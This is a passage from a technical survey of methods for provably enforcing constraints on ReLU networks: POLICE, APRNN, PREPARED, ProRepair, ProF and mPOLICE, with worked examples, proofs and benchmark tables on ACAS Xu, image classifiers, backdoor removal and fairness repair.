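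Balestriero and LeCun give a shorter proof. If all the region's vertices have the same signs, they lie in one piece of the network's partition of the input space. The pieces are convex, so that piece contains the whole region. This proof depends on defining the pieces by their signs. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that the set of inputs with a given activation pattern is always convex, but point out that a set on which the network computes one affine function may not be.

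The function ReLU(min(x, y)) shows the difference. A ReLU network can compute it, since min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y). The function follows the same affine formula, f = 0, around both (−1, 3) and (3, −1), but at their midpoint, (1, 1), it equals 1. Comparing the affine formulas at the two ends would miss this problem, but comparing the signs of the neurons' pre-activations would catch it, because x − y is negative at one end and positive at the other.

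### Why equal signs are not necessary

Balestriero and LeCun prove only that equal signs are sufficient. The earlier counterexample, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, refutes their claim that equal signs are also necessary. POLICE would alter this network on the interval from −1 to 1 even though it is already affine there. Each neuron has one positive and one negative vertex value, so both votes tie and default to plus, and both shifts are 1. The function on the interval becomes (x + 1) − (1 − x) = 2x, which doubles the slope, though further training could undo this change.

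Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give the exact condition for a network with one hidden layer. Kinks can cancel only if they lie along the same boundary, so they group the neurons by boundary. Within a group, every pre-activation is a multiple kᵢ·g of a single function g. If aᵢ is the neuron's output weight, the kinks cancel exactly when

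sum of aᵢkᵢ over the neurons with kᵢ > 0 = sum of aᵢkᵢ over the neurons with kᵢ < 0.

The left side is the slope, measured along g, that the group contributes where g is positive, and the right side is the slope it contributes where g is negative. In the counterexample, g = x and both sides equal 1. If the two ReLUs were added instead of subtracted, the right side would be −1, and the function would be ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, which has a kink at zero. The network is affine on the whole input space if every group passes this test, and checking every group takes polynomial time. The same reasoning applies to a region with non-zero volume, except that only the boundaries that cut through its interior matter.

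With two hidden layers, there is probably no fast exact test, because Stargalla and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a network is non-affine is NP-complete. Like Wurm's hardness proof for verification, theirs encodes a logic puzzle in the network. Each solution is a corner of a cube, and the output rises above zero near that corner. If there is no solution, the output is zero everywhere, so the network is affine exactly when the puzzle is unsolvable. The result concerns the whole input space, but the proof also works on a simplex large enough to contain the cube. With n inputs, such a simplex has only n + 1 vertices, so the problem is hard even on regions with few vertices. Unless P = NP, any fast test that never wrongly accepts a network must reject some networks that are affine.

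It is unclear how often POLICE makes unnecessary shifts in practice. Exact cancellation requires a precise relation between weights, and Hanin and Rolnick show that for typical weights, most activation patterns correspond to different affine functions. They also describe a case that doesn't need finely tuned weights, in which every neuron in a later layer is off, so sign changes in the layers before it don't affect the output. POLICE would still shift those earlier neurons.

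### Imposing the rule during training

Balestriero and LeCun apply the shifts throughout training. At each step, their code adds the vertices to the mini-batch, the group of training examples that the network processes together. POLICE computes the shifts from the current weights, and the training examples pass through the shifted network. The loss therefore measures the errors of a network that is already affine on the region, and ordinary gradient descent adapts the parameters to this restriction. After the last step, the user permanently adds the final shifts to the biases. The resulting network has the original architecture and takes no longer to run than before. It is also continuous, unlike a network repaired with PRDNN.

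The shift prevents training from adjusting a neuron's bias while the boundary of the original neuron, w·x + b, cuts through the region. The shifted neuron computes w·(x − v*), which does not contain b, so the loss has zero gradient with respect to b and training can change the neuron only through its weights. Its boundary can turn about the vertex v*, but it can't move away from v* until the weights have changed enough that a different vertex is the worst one or the original boundary no longer cuts through the region.

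The network is guaranteed to be affine on the chosen region at every training step. Balestriero and LeCun show this for a network with two inputs after 5, 50 and 10,000 steps. The affine function itself changes during training. In the earlier example, the network is affine on the interval from 0 to 2, where it computes 2 − x. If the output may not exceed 1, the network still breaks that rule for every x in the interval below 1.

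A user who wants a given slope matrix A can add a loss term that penalizes the difference between A and the network's slope. This requires measuring the slope at only one point, because the slope is the same throughout the region. To determine the function fully in the region, the user must also specify the output at one point. For an inequality, penalizing violations at the region's vertices is enough. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) uses this approach to train robot controllers.

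Such penalties may leave a small violation, but POLICE makes it easy to measure. By the vertex lemma, evaluating the trained network at the vertices gives the exact worst-case violation. The user can then accept the network or continue training.

With plain ReLUs, training may also get stuck. If all the votes in one layer are negative, the layer outputs zero throughout the region, so the network is constant there. Changing the later layers can alter the constant but cannot produce a slope. Balestriero and LeCun's examples use the leaky ReLU, which avoids this problem because its slope is non-zero on both sides.

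The paper's evidence on accuracy is limited. It shows plots for a three-layer classifier and four-layer regression networks, all with two inputs and 256 neurons per layer. Within the region, the classifier's decision boundary is a straight line, as the constraint requires. Outside it, the networks closely fit the training data or the target function. But the paper reports no error rates, so it does not show how much accuracy a network loses. The loss must depend partly on the target, because an affine function can closely approximate a target that is nearly linear in the region but not one that curves strongly there.

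### Training time

POLICE runs in O(KP) time, where P is the number of vertices and K is the time to evaluate the network once. For a fully connected network with L layers of n neurons each, K is roughly proportional to Ln². The time per vertex therefore doubles when the depth doubles and quadruples when the width doubles.

If a mini-batch contains N examples, the network has to process N + P inputs instead of N, so each training step should take 1 + P/N times as long. Balestriero and LeCun measured the time for a forward and a backward pass with N = 1,024, averaged over 1,024 runs. The region was a simplex, which has one more vertex than the network has input dimensions. The last column of the table gives the prediction.

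| Inputs | Depth | Width | Unconstrained | POLICE | Measured slow-down | Predicted slow-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 256 | 0.9 ms | 4.3 ms | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 1.3 ms | 7.7 ms | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 27.9 ms | 40.3 ms | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 784 | 2 | 1,024 | 0.9 ms | 5.2 ms | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 784 | 8 | 1,024 | 3.1 ms | 20.4 ms | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| 3,072 | 6 | 4,096 | 51.9 ms | 202.2 ms | 3.9 | 4.0 |

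The prediction is accurate only for the largest network. Its simplex has 3,073 vertices, three times the number of training examples, so the network should need about four times as much computation, and the measured factor was 3.9. Balestriero and LeCun's code repository lists a factor of 3.8 for a network with the same width and number of inputs but only two layers.

In the smaller networks, the extra time has little to do with the number of vertices. With two inputs, the three vertices should add less than half a percent to the work, but the slow-down was as high as 5.7. POLICE added about 1.7 ms per layer in the first network, 1.6 ms in the second and 2.2 ms in both networks with 784 inputs. This looks like a fixed overhead for the vote and the shift in each layer, whatever the number of vertices. The wide network with two inputs needed about 3 ms more per layer, but this was small compared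 with the 27.9 ms the pass already took. Balestriero and LeCun describe their implementation as naive and expect optimisation to greatly reduce the slow-down.

An overhead of this kind grows in proportion to depth. The repository also includes a network with two inputs and 16 layers of 512 neurons, for which the time rose from 3.0 to 30.7 ms. The added time is again 1.7 ms per layer. The total rose by a factor of 10.2, well above the paper's range of 1.4 to 6.6, mainly because the unconstrained network is so fast.

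The other timings also depend on the region being a simplex. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 vertices, which would double the work for a mini-batch of 1,024. A 20-dimensional box has more than a million vertices and would multiply the work by 1,025. Bouvier and colleagues warn that this growth makes boxes impractical in high dimensions. A user could enclose the box in a simplex with far fewer vertices, but the network would then have to be affine on a larger region.

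In low dimensions, POLICE compares well with PRDNN. For the head-on region of ACAS Xu, POLICE would process just 32 vertices per training step, whereas PRDNN would have to list every linear region inside the box. Hanin and Rolnick estimate that a typical network with m neurons and n inputs has up to about mⁿ/n! linear regions in the whole input space, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁰ for a network of this size. However, PRDNN leaves the kinks inside the region and corrects the function around them, while POLICE removes them, so each advisory's score has to be a single affine function of the five inputs throughout the region.

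### The convex hull problem

POLICE handles one convex region. If a user pools the vertices of two regions and runs the algorithm once, the network also becomes affine in the gap between them. This happens because the proof of affinity applies to every weighted average of the pooled vertices, and these averages fill the convex hull of the two regions together. Ataei and colleagues call this the convex hull problem.

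Pooling can make two compatible rules impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the output should be 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, and 1 on the interval from 2 to 3. A continuous function can do both by rising between 1 and 2. But after pooling, the network is affine from 0 to 3, so if it is 0 on the first interval, it must also be 0 on the second, however it is trained.

Even when one affine function satisfies both rules, the network loses flexibility in the gap. Two unit squares side by side, 10 units apart, have a total area of 2, but their convex hull has an area of 12. A non-convex region, such as an L-shape, causes the same problem. The user must either make the network affine on the region's convex hull or split the region into several convex parts.

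Processing the regions one after the other doesn't solve the problem, because the second run can undo the first. This can happen with a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), another with corners (3, 0.5), (3, 1.5) and (4, 1.5), and a neuron z = y − 0.8.

- On the first triangle, the neuron's values are −0.8, −0.8 and 0.2. The vote gives minus, and the shift produces z = y − 1.
- On the second triangle, the values are now −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The vote gives plus, and the shift produces z = y − 0.5.
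- Back on the first triangle, the values are −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so the neuron's boundary cuts through it again.

No bias gives this neuron both of the signs selected by vote. Its pre-activation is y + b, so a minus sign on the first triangle requires b ≤ −1, and a plus sign on the second requires b ≥ −0.5. Swapping the two signs is also impossible. A large enough shift would give the neuron the same sign on both triangles, but if every neuron has the same sign on both, the network is again affine on their convex hull.

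To avoid this, at least one neuron must have opposite signs on the two regions, so its boundary must pass between them. The boundary of y + b is always horizontal, and no horizontal line separates these triangles. The vertical line x = 2 does, but making it the neuron's boundary requires changing the weights as well as the bias. Balestriero and LeCun left multiple regions as future work, and Ataei and colleagues' mPOLICE later handled them by adjusting both weights and biases.

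## 2023 to 2026: linear programs over vertices, then bounds without vertices

POLICE makes one region affine by shifting biases and leaves the user to impose the rule through training. APRNN, a repair tool that Tao and colleagues released in 2023, solves for weights as well as biases, handles many regions at once and includes the rule in its linear programs. It still needs a condition for every vertex, which limits it to boxes of about 16 dimensions. The later tools PREPARED, ProRepair and ProF avoid using vertices by computing bounds on the network's output over a region, though these bounds are usually looser than the true range.

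### APRNN: linear conditions that imply the rule

Tao and colleagues replace the exact repair problem with a stricter, linear one. Any parameters that satisfy the linear conditions obey the rule, but the conditions also exclude some parameters that obey it.

The conditions come from a reference point that the user chooses for each region. APRNN runs this point through the original network and records the sign of every pre-activation. It then requires every neuron to have its recorded sign at all the region's vertices. With the signs fixed, the output of a network with two hidden layers at a vertex v is W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁v + b₁) + b₂) + b₃. This is linear in W₁, b₁, b₂ and b₃ together if W₂ and W₃ stay fixed. One LP can therefore change the weights of one layer, the biases of that layer and the biases of all later layers. Tao and colleagues found that changing the extra biases improves the repair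 in practice.

To change the weights of several layers, APRNN solves a sequence of LPs:

1. The first LP adjusts an early layer so that the network has constant signs on every region up to some chosen depth.
2. Further LPs do the same for deeper layers. Each one starts from the values that the vertices take after the layers already adjusted.
3. The last LP adjusts a late layer and also requires the output at every vertex to obey the rule.

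Each LP minimises the change in the parameters together with the change in the outputs at the vertices. The rule then holds throughout each region by the vertex lemma.

Tao and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and three hidden neurons, whose pre-activations are −x, x − 2 and 0.5x. The network's output is 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ + h₃ − 0.5, where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the hidden neurons' outputs. It should lie between −0.1 and 0.1 when x is between −1.5 and −0.5, and between 0 and 0.4 when x is between 1.5 and 3. The original network breaks both constraints because it outputs 0.25 at x = −1.5 and 0.5 at x = 2. This is the network in which correcting only the interval endpoints failed, because the second neuron switches on at x = 2.

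The first LP changes the second neuron's pre-activation to 0.75x − 2.25, which reaches zero only at x = 3, and changes the third neuron's to x/3. The network is now affine on both intervals. The second LP lowers h₁'s output weight from 0.5 to 0.2 and h₃'s from 1 to 0.6, and raises the output bias from −0.5 to −0.2. The output then falls from 0.1 to −0.1 across the first interval and rises from 0.1 to 0.4 across the second, so both rules hold.

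Each region has its own reference point, so a neuron can be active in one region and inactive in another. This solves the two-triangle case where POLICE failed, because the LP can also change a neuron's weights to rotate its boundary so that it passes between the triangles.

The choice of reference points can decide whether the LP has a solution. Suppose the output of the original three-neuron network must be at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3 and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. All three inputs lie in the same linear region. If they stay in one region, the output at 3 is the average of the other two and cannot exceed 0.45. PRDNN fails here because it never moves the boundaries between regions. APRNN also fails if the reference points keep the inputs in one region, but it succeeds if the user chooses 1.5 as the reference point for the first input. The second neuron must then be off at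 2.5 and on at 3, which puts a boundary between them.

APRNN's running time is polynomial in the total number of vertices, the size of the network and the number of LPs in the sequence. It is therefore exponential in the input dimension for a box, but stays short in any dimension for a region with few vertices.

### Repairs of image classifiers and ACAS Xu

Tao and colleagues compared APRNN with REASSURE and their own faster version of PRDNN. In one test, each tool had to correct a digit classifier's answers on 100 foggy images. The table gives the drawdown and the gain in accuracy on 9,000 other foggy images, both in percentage points, and the repair time.

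| Network | APRNN | PRDNN | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, width 100 | 1.3 / 31.5 / 5 s | 2.1 / 23.3 / 187 s | 0 / 0 / 490 s |
| 9 layers, width 100 | 2.7 / 19.1 / 92 s | 9.6 / 9.2 / 11 s | 0 / 0 / 1,503 s |
| 9 layers, width 200 | 1.4 / 24.7 / 372 s | 3.9 / 6.6 / 15 s | 0 / 0 / 15,356 s |

APRNN had the best gain on all three networks and less drawdown than PRDNN, though PRDNN was faster on the two deeper ones. REASSURE's patches affected only the 100 images. A lookup table that stored the right answers did equally well on both accuracy measures and took less than a second to build.

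The method also worked on much larger networks when the guarantee covered only individual images. Tao and colleagues corrected 50 errors at a time in two image classifiers, ResNet152 with 60 million parameters and VGG19 with 144 million. Each repair changed one late layer and took between 32 and 61 minutes. The largest drawdown was 1.33 points. PRDNN ran out of memory on all of these tasks.

APRNN was tested on regions built from five foggy images of the digit 8, each rotated by seven angles from −30 to 30 degrees. The seven versions of an image are the vertices of a polytope in the 784-dimensional space of pixels. With only 35 vertices in all, APRNN repaired the nine-layer network of width 100 in 59 seconds, and accuracy on ordinary digits rose by 0.07 points. The points inside each polytope are weighted averages of the seven images, so the guarantee does not cover the same digit turned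 by 5 degrees. Even so, accuracy on the five images, rotated in steps of one degree, rose from 35.8% to 99.3%.

PRDNN could not handle these polytopes, so Tao and colleagues gave it 3,187 two-dimensional pieces of them. After 3,834 seconds, the network it produced still violated the rule elsewhere in the polytopes. REASSURE ran for a day on the same pieces without finishing. Repairing only 500 linear regions took it 9,958 seconds and increased the network from 150,210 parameters to 318 million. The enlarged network took a minute to classify one image.

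APRNN's ACAS Xu repair covered five-dimensional boxes, whereas PRDNN's earlier repair covered only two-dimensional slices. Tao and colleagues chose 24 boxes that contained violations of the network's five safety properties, and required the repaired network to satisfy the properties and give a single advisory throughout each box. APRNN did this in 56 seconds. The repair also corrected all 169,625 known violations outside the boxes, but it introduced violations at 0.6% of 284 million points where the original network had been safe.

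Tao and colleagues then covered the whole input space of the five properties with boxes and cut each box into 120 simplices, which gave 27,600 regions. After a repair that took 102 seconds, the network provably satisfies all five properties everywhere they apply. The network has to be affine on each simplex, but not on the whole space. However, neighbouring simplices share vertices, so a neuron's pre-activation can have opposite signs on two neighbours only if it is zero on the side they share. Tao and colleagues do not report drawdown for this repair, so its effect on the network's other advice is unknown.

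APRNN can also repair some networks without ReLUs, such as those that use Hardswish, an activation that is zero below −3, equal to its input above 3 and curved in between. APRNN pushes every pre-activation out of the curved part, which is a much larger change than fixing a sign. Correcting 100 foggy images lowered accuracy by 25 points in a Hardswish network with three layers of width 100, and by 1.3 points in the ReLU network of the same size.

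### Where the vertex program breaks down

Tao and colleagues tested how many input dimensions APRNN could handle by requiring the smallest digit classifier to keep the right label when any of d chosen pixels changed by up to 0.1. These changes form a d-dimensional box. With 16 pixels, the box has 65,536 corners, and the repair took 13,193 seconds. In a variant, they divided all the pixels into d groups and changed the pixels in each group together. APRNN handled up to 14 groups within the time limit of 20,000 seconds, taking 18,552 seconds for 14.

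In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that for one 16-dimensional region, APRNN builds an LP with over a billion coefficients, which takes more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory to solve. If the LP adjusts the first layer, each of the region's 65,536 vertices adds one inequality for each of 100 neurons, and each inequality contains up to 784 weights. That makes up to about 5 billion coefficients, although pixels with the value zero remove many of them.

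Repairs may also reduce accuracy, but the two groups got different results. Tao and colleagues found that accuracy fell by less than 0.5 points in every 16-pixel repair. Ma and colleagues repeated the test on 20 other digits with the same type of network and the same size of change. Two repairs failed, one because its LP had no solution and one for lack of memory, and the worst of the other 18 reduced accuracy by 20 points. Tao and colleagues used foggy images while Ma and colleagues used training images, which could explain the gap, as could the layers adjusted, which may have differed.

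Repairing several regions at once is harder still, because each region adds constraints while the number of parameters stays the same. With five regions on the digit classifier, APRNN succeeded in all 20 trials up to 11 dimensions, in 17 of 20 at 12 dimensions and in none at 13. On a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it repaired a single nine-dimensional region in 15 of 20 trials and a ten-dimensional region in none.

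### PREPARED: bounding a layer while its weights are unknown

A verifier can calculate limits on a network's outputs over a box without visiting the corners. It starts from a lower and an upper limit for each input and calculates limits for each neuron, layer by layer. Repair cannot use this calculation directly because the limits depend on the weights, which are unknown. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) introduces a tool, PREPARED, that solves this by making the limits unknowns of the LP as well.

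Take a single neuron that computes ReLU(wx + b), where x can be anything from −1 to 2. For a given w, the product wx is largest at one end of the interval, so its maximum is the larger of −w and 2w. An LP cannot say "the larger of", but it can require a number U to be at least as large as both:

U ≥ −w and U ≥ 2w.

Two more inequalities take care of the bias and the ReLU:

Y ≥ U + b and Y ≥ 0.

Whatever w and b the solver chooses, the neuron's output on the interval is now at most Y. Suppose w starts at 2 and b at −1, so the output reaches 3, and the rule is that it must not exceed 1. Adding Y ≤ 1 to the LP and minimising the larger of the changes to w and b gives w = 4/3 and b = −5/3, a change of 2/3 in each.

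The pre-activation of the repaired neuron runs from −3 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 2, so the neuron still switches on inside the region, at x = 1.25. APRNN would have to keep the neuron off throughout the region, which takes a change of 1 and makes the output zero on the whole interval, or keep it on throughout, which takes a change of 5/3. PREPARED never fixes the sign of a pre-activation, so the network does not have to be affine on the region.

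A neuron with many inputs needs the same pair of inequalities for each product, and another pair for its lower limit. A first-layer neuron with 784 inputs therefore needs 3,136 inequalities, whereas the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. The limits on the pre-activation are exact in this layer because each input can reach its worst value independently of the others.

After the first layer, PREPARED must lose some precision in two places. One is the lower limit of a ReLU's output. The exact limit is max(z, 0), where z is the unknown lower limit of the pre-activation, but requiring a number to be at most max(z, 0) is not a linear condition. Tao and Thakur instead use c·z, with a constant c between 0 and 1 that they fix in advance. This lower limit is always valid but can be too low. With c = 1, for example, a neuron that is off throughout the region gets a negative lower limit, although its output is zero.

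The other place is the next layer, whose inputs already have unknown limits. If its weights were also unknown, they would multiply these limits and the problem would no longer be linear. PREPARED therefore keeps the weights of later layers fixed and solves only for their biases, much as a single LP in APRNN does. The user can also freeze the first layers. The LP is then polynomial in the size of the layers still editable, which makes the method usable on large networks.

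Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on problems from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. No efficient competitor existed for general regions, so they built two, each of which repeated an older method's repair until the network passed verification. One used APRNN, and the other used DL2, which trains with penalties.

| Task | Time limit | PREPARED | DL2 with verifier | APRNN with verifier |
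|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce one violated property | 600 s | 423 of 423 | 185 | 117 |
| Enforce all properties of a network | 3,600 s | 62 of 66 | 45 | 48 |

PREPARED took at most 45 seconds for a single property. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) later moved from constraining a network's outputs to constraining its gradients, which describe how fast the outputs change with the inputs.

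### ProRepair: moving the features and splitting the region

Ma and colleagues think APRNN loses accuracy because it changes late layers. The early layers of a classifier turn an input into a list of numbers, its features, and the last few layers assign a label to them. Changing the last layers alters the labels of many inputs at once, including ones the network got right. ProRepair leaves the last layers alone and adjusts the early ones, so that a misclassified input gets features that the last layers already label correctly.

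The set of all such places is too complicated to compute exactly. ProRepair looks for one small box inside it, which Ma and colleagues call a proxy box:

1. Centre a box on the current features of the faulty input. In most tests, it extends 0.1 in each direction.
2. Use a verifier to compute a linear lower bound for each condition on the output, such as "the score for 8 is at least the score for 3", over the whole box.
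3. If every bound is non-negative on the box, the last layers give the right answer everywhere in it, and the search stops.
4. Otherwise, move the centre to the corner of the box where the bounds of the unproven conditions have the highest sum, and repeat.

Ordinary gradient descent then trains the early layers to bring the input's features to the centre of the box. If the features end up within the box's half-width of the centre, they are inside the box and the answer is right.

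This procedure corrects single inputs. For a region, ProRepair alternates between repair and verification, as Goldberger and colleagues do. The verifier computes linear lower bounds for the whole network over the region, and ProRepair picks the input where these bounds are worst. If the network fails there, ProRepair corrects that input. It then halves every region that remains unverified and continues with the halves. It cuts along the input dimension where the region's width multiplied by the dimension's influence on the bounds is largest.

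ProRepair returns a network only when every piece has passed verification, so its guarantee is as strong as APRNN's. The loop may reach its limit of 10,000 pieces without success, which does not show that no repair exists. Each round takes time proportional to at most the square of the depth and the cube of the width. The running time does not depend directly on the number of corners, but a region that is hard to verify can need many pieces.

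Ma and colleagues collected 36 ACAS Xu networks that violate the same property. The property concerns a distant intruder much slower than the aircraft, and they required "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score there. ProRepair repaired all 36 networks, taking 0.9 to 21 seconds each and ending with 22 to 445 pieces. It occasionally called an exact verifier for the hardest pieces. APRNN repaired eight of the networks.

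The score of 36 to 8 may understate what APRNN can do, and the comparison leaves out PREPARED. One of APRNN's 28 failures was on the network that Tao and colleagues had repaired for five properties at once, after dividing the input space into 27,600 simplices. Ma and colleagues describe a division into more than 500 parts, so APRNN might have done better with a finer one. They also call APRNN, PRDNN and REASSURE the only provable methods for networks of medium size or larger, and their overview of methods and their experiments both omit PREPARED. PREPARED had come out the year before and had beaten APRNN by a wide margin on different problems. ProRepair is therefore the best of the methods they compared, but the evidence does not show whether it is better than PREPARED.

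ProRepair clearly outperforms APRNN in high dimensions. It repaired CIFAR-10 regions of 20 dimensions in all 50 trials and regions of 160 dimensions in 41 of 50, usually in one or two seconds. It also succeeded in 49 of 50 trials on regions where all 784 pixels of a digit could vary. Each pixel in that test could change by only 0.001, a hundredth of the change in the 16-pixel tests, which makes the regions much easier to verify.

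The effect on accuracy is clearest in a test on backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants during training to make the network mislabel images containing a certain pattern, called the trigger. Ma and colleagues repaired 24 image classifiers, using 50 images with the trigger for each.

| | ProRepair | APRNN |
|---|---|---|
| Successful repairs | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Smallest accuracy loss | 0.05 points | 0.7 points |
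| Largest accuracy loss | 4.9 points | 92.2 points |
| Repair time | 1.2 to 2.3 s | 142 to 1,748 s |

ProRepair lost 1.9 percentage points of accuracy on average. APRNN's worst repair reduced a traffic-sign classifier's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.4%, even though the repaired network met the specification on all 50 images. On two of the CIFAR-10 networks, however, APRNN lost less accuracy than ProRepair. In all of these repairs, the guarantee covers only the 50 images. The networks repaired by ProRepair also correctly classified about 73% of other images with the trigger, but without a guarantee.

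### What looser bounds give up

When a tool calculates limits for each neuron separately, it ignores how the neurons' outputs are related. For example, if two identical neurons both output x on the interval from 0 to 1, and a network subtracts one from the other, the network's output is always zero. But each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so separate limits allow a result anywhere from −1 to 1. If the output must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, the network would seem to break the rule. A repair method that relies on these limits would shrink the weights unnecessarily, and if it could change only the output bias, it would find no solution. APRNN would check the two ends of the interval, find an output of zero at both, and leave the network unchanged.

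ProF, a tool for repairing unfair classifiers, shows how much the precision of the bounds matters. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, want a classifier to give the same decision to people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as age or gender. Their example has two inputs. The protected one, x₁, ranges from 0 to 8, and the other, x₂, may vary from −1 to 1. The network computes

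y = 1 − 0.1·ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1·ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂),

and the decision is positive if y is at least zero. At (4, 0) the value is 0.2, but at (8, 1) it is −0.6, so the network treats the two people differently.

Suppose the repair may change only the last layer and should make every decision in this region positive. Each ReLU can output up to 14, so separate limits allow a sum of 28. No input produces more than 16, however, because x₂ raises one pre-activation by as much as it lowers the other. ProF keeps part of this connection by using symbolic bounds, which limit each neuron's output by a linear function of the inputs instead of a fixed number. These allow a sum of at most 19.6. The smallest total change to the two output weights is then:

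| Bounds on the hidden neurons | Largest sum they allow | Total change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 16 | 0.075 |
| Symbolic | 19.6 | 0.098 |
| Separate limits | 28 | 0.129 |

Ma, Xuan and colleagues prove that the symbolic version never needs a larger change than the version with separate limits, because any repair that works for the looser separate limits also works for the tighter symbolic bounds. Some repairs work only with the symbolic bounds, so the version with separate limits can miss them. This fits their experiments, in which the networks that ProF repaired with symbolic bounds were consistently more accurate than those it repaired with separate limits.

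ProF combines the bounds with a mixed-integer program, which is an LP in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Fairness requires that all decisions in a region be positive or that all be negative, and linear inequalities alone cannot express this "or". ProF therefore adds one unknown per region, which is 1 if the decisions must all be positive and 0 if they must all be negative. Solving such a program can take exponential time in the worst case, but 100 regions need only 100 of these unknowns, however many neurons the network has. Before solving the program, ProF trains the earlier layers to give similar people similar features, which narrows the bounds.

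In tests on four data sets about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending, ProF made the network provably fair in all 100 chosen regions, in 18 seconds on average. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points. In the full data sets, the share of people whose decision depended on a protected attribute fell from 10.6% to 0.4%, although the guarantee covers only the chosen regions.

Whether ProRepair can finish depends on the quality of the bounds. Ma and colleagues ran it with three verifiers on the CIFAR-10 regions. The table shows the number of successful repairs out of 50.

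| Verifier | 20 dimensions | 80 dimensions | 120 dimensions | 160 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits | 49 | 22 | 6 | 0 |
| CROWN-Forward | 50 | 48 | 45 | 34 |
| auto-LiRPA, the most precise | 50 | 49 | 48 | 41 |

At 160 dimensions, auto-LiRPA led to repairs for 41 of the regions, so repairs existed for at least that many, but the verifier with separate limits confirmed none.

Splitting a region makes the bounds tighter. In the example of the two identical neurons, cutting the interval at 0.5 is enough to prove the rule without changing the network. Each neuron's output varies by only 0.5 on each half, so separate limits put the difference between −0.5 and 0.5. In d dimensions, however, cutting every direction once gives 2ᵈ pieces, as many as a box has corners. A method based on bounds avoids this growth only if a few well-chosen cuts are enough. On the 36 ACAS Xu networks,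 ProRepair always succeeded with its own way of choosing cuts, taking 150 steps on average. When Ma and colleagues had it cut the widest direction instead, it took 358 steps on average and failed on two networks.

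## 2025: several regions at once through sign patterns and quadratic programs

PREPARED, ProRepair and ProF allow a network to be nonlinear inside the constrained region, but their bounds are looser. In 2025, Ataei and colleagues released mPOLICE, which keeps the exact vertex argument behind POLICE and extends it to several separate regions, a case that Balestriero and LeCun had left open. It adjusts weights as well as biases and gives each region its own activation pattern, so the network can compute a different affine function in each. The finished network keeps its original architecture and takes no longer to run.

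### The steps of one enforcement

Suppose the user has chosen m regions. The full problem is to pick a sign s, either +1 or −1, for each neuron in each region, together with new weights and biases, so that

s·(w·v + b) ≥ δ

for every neuron at every vertex v. In deeper layers, v stands for the values that the vertex produces in the layer before. No two regions may have the same complete list of signs, or the convex hull problem would return. Among all solutions, the best one changes the parameters least.

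Solving for the weights and signs together is difficult because unknown weights in successive layers multiply each other, and because the signs can take only two values while the weights vary continuously. The second reason makes it a mixed-integer problem, but this does not prove that choosing the signs is NP-hard, because some mixed-integer problems have a structure that makes them easy. A proof would have to show that any fast method for choosing signs could also be used to solve a known NP-hard problem quickly.

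mPOLICE avoids the full problem by working through the layers in order and choosing the signs before the weights:

1. Compute each neuron's pre-activation at the vertices of every region.
2. Give the neuron a provisional sign in each region, either by majority vote over the vertices or from the average of the vertex values.
3. If two regions have the same pattern, flip a sign in one of them so that the patterns differ.
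4. For each neuron, solve a QP for the smallest change ‖Δw‖² + ‖Δb‖² that gives it the chosen sign, with margin δ, at all vertices of all regions.
5. Pass the vertices through the adjusted layer and continue with the next one.

Each neuron has its own weights and bias, so the QPs within a layer are independent. The QP for a neuron with n inputs has n + 1 unknowns and one inequality for each vertex of each region.

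A first-layer pre-activation is affine, so its average over the vertices equals its value at the average of the vertices. The averaging rule therefore gives the same first-layer signs as APRNN would if the user chose that average as the reference point for the region. The two methods differ more in later steps, because APRNN includes the output rule in its last LP, while mPOLICE leaves the output rule to training.

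### The quadratic program for one neuron

A single neuron z = x and the regions [0, 1] and [2, 3] show what the QP does. The neuron starts with w = 1 and b = 0, and δ is 0.1. To be positive on the first interval and negative on the second, it must satisfy

b ≥ 0.1, w + b ≥ 0.1, 2w + b ≤ −0.1, 3w + b ≤ −0.1.

The QP minimises (w − 1)² + b² under these conditions. Subtracting the second condition from the third gives w ≤ −0.2, so the weight must change sign. The smallest change is at w = −0.2 and b = 0.3, where the second and third conditions hold with equality. The squared change is 1.2² + 0.3² = 1.53.

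With the opposite signs, the neuron already slopes the right way, so only the condition w + b ≤ −0.1 matters. The nearest point on the line w + b = −0.1 is w = 0.45, b = −0.55. The table also lists the two choices that give both intervals the same sign.

| Signs on [0, 1] and [2, 3] | w | b | Squared change | Where the neuron switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | x = −0.1 |
| −, + | 0.45 | −0.55 | 0.605 | x = 1.22 |
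| −, − | 0.07 | −0.31 | 0.961 | x = 4.43 |
| +, − | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1.53 | x = 1.5 |

Both sign rules would choose plus for both intervals, which gives by far the lowest objective value. But if this were the network's only neuron, the two regions would share a pattern, and mPOLICE would have to flip one of the signs. Flipping the first gives an objective value of 0.605 and flipping the second gives 1.53, so which sign it flips can matter as much as the QP itself.

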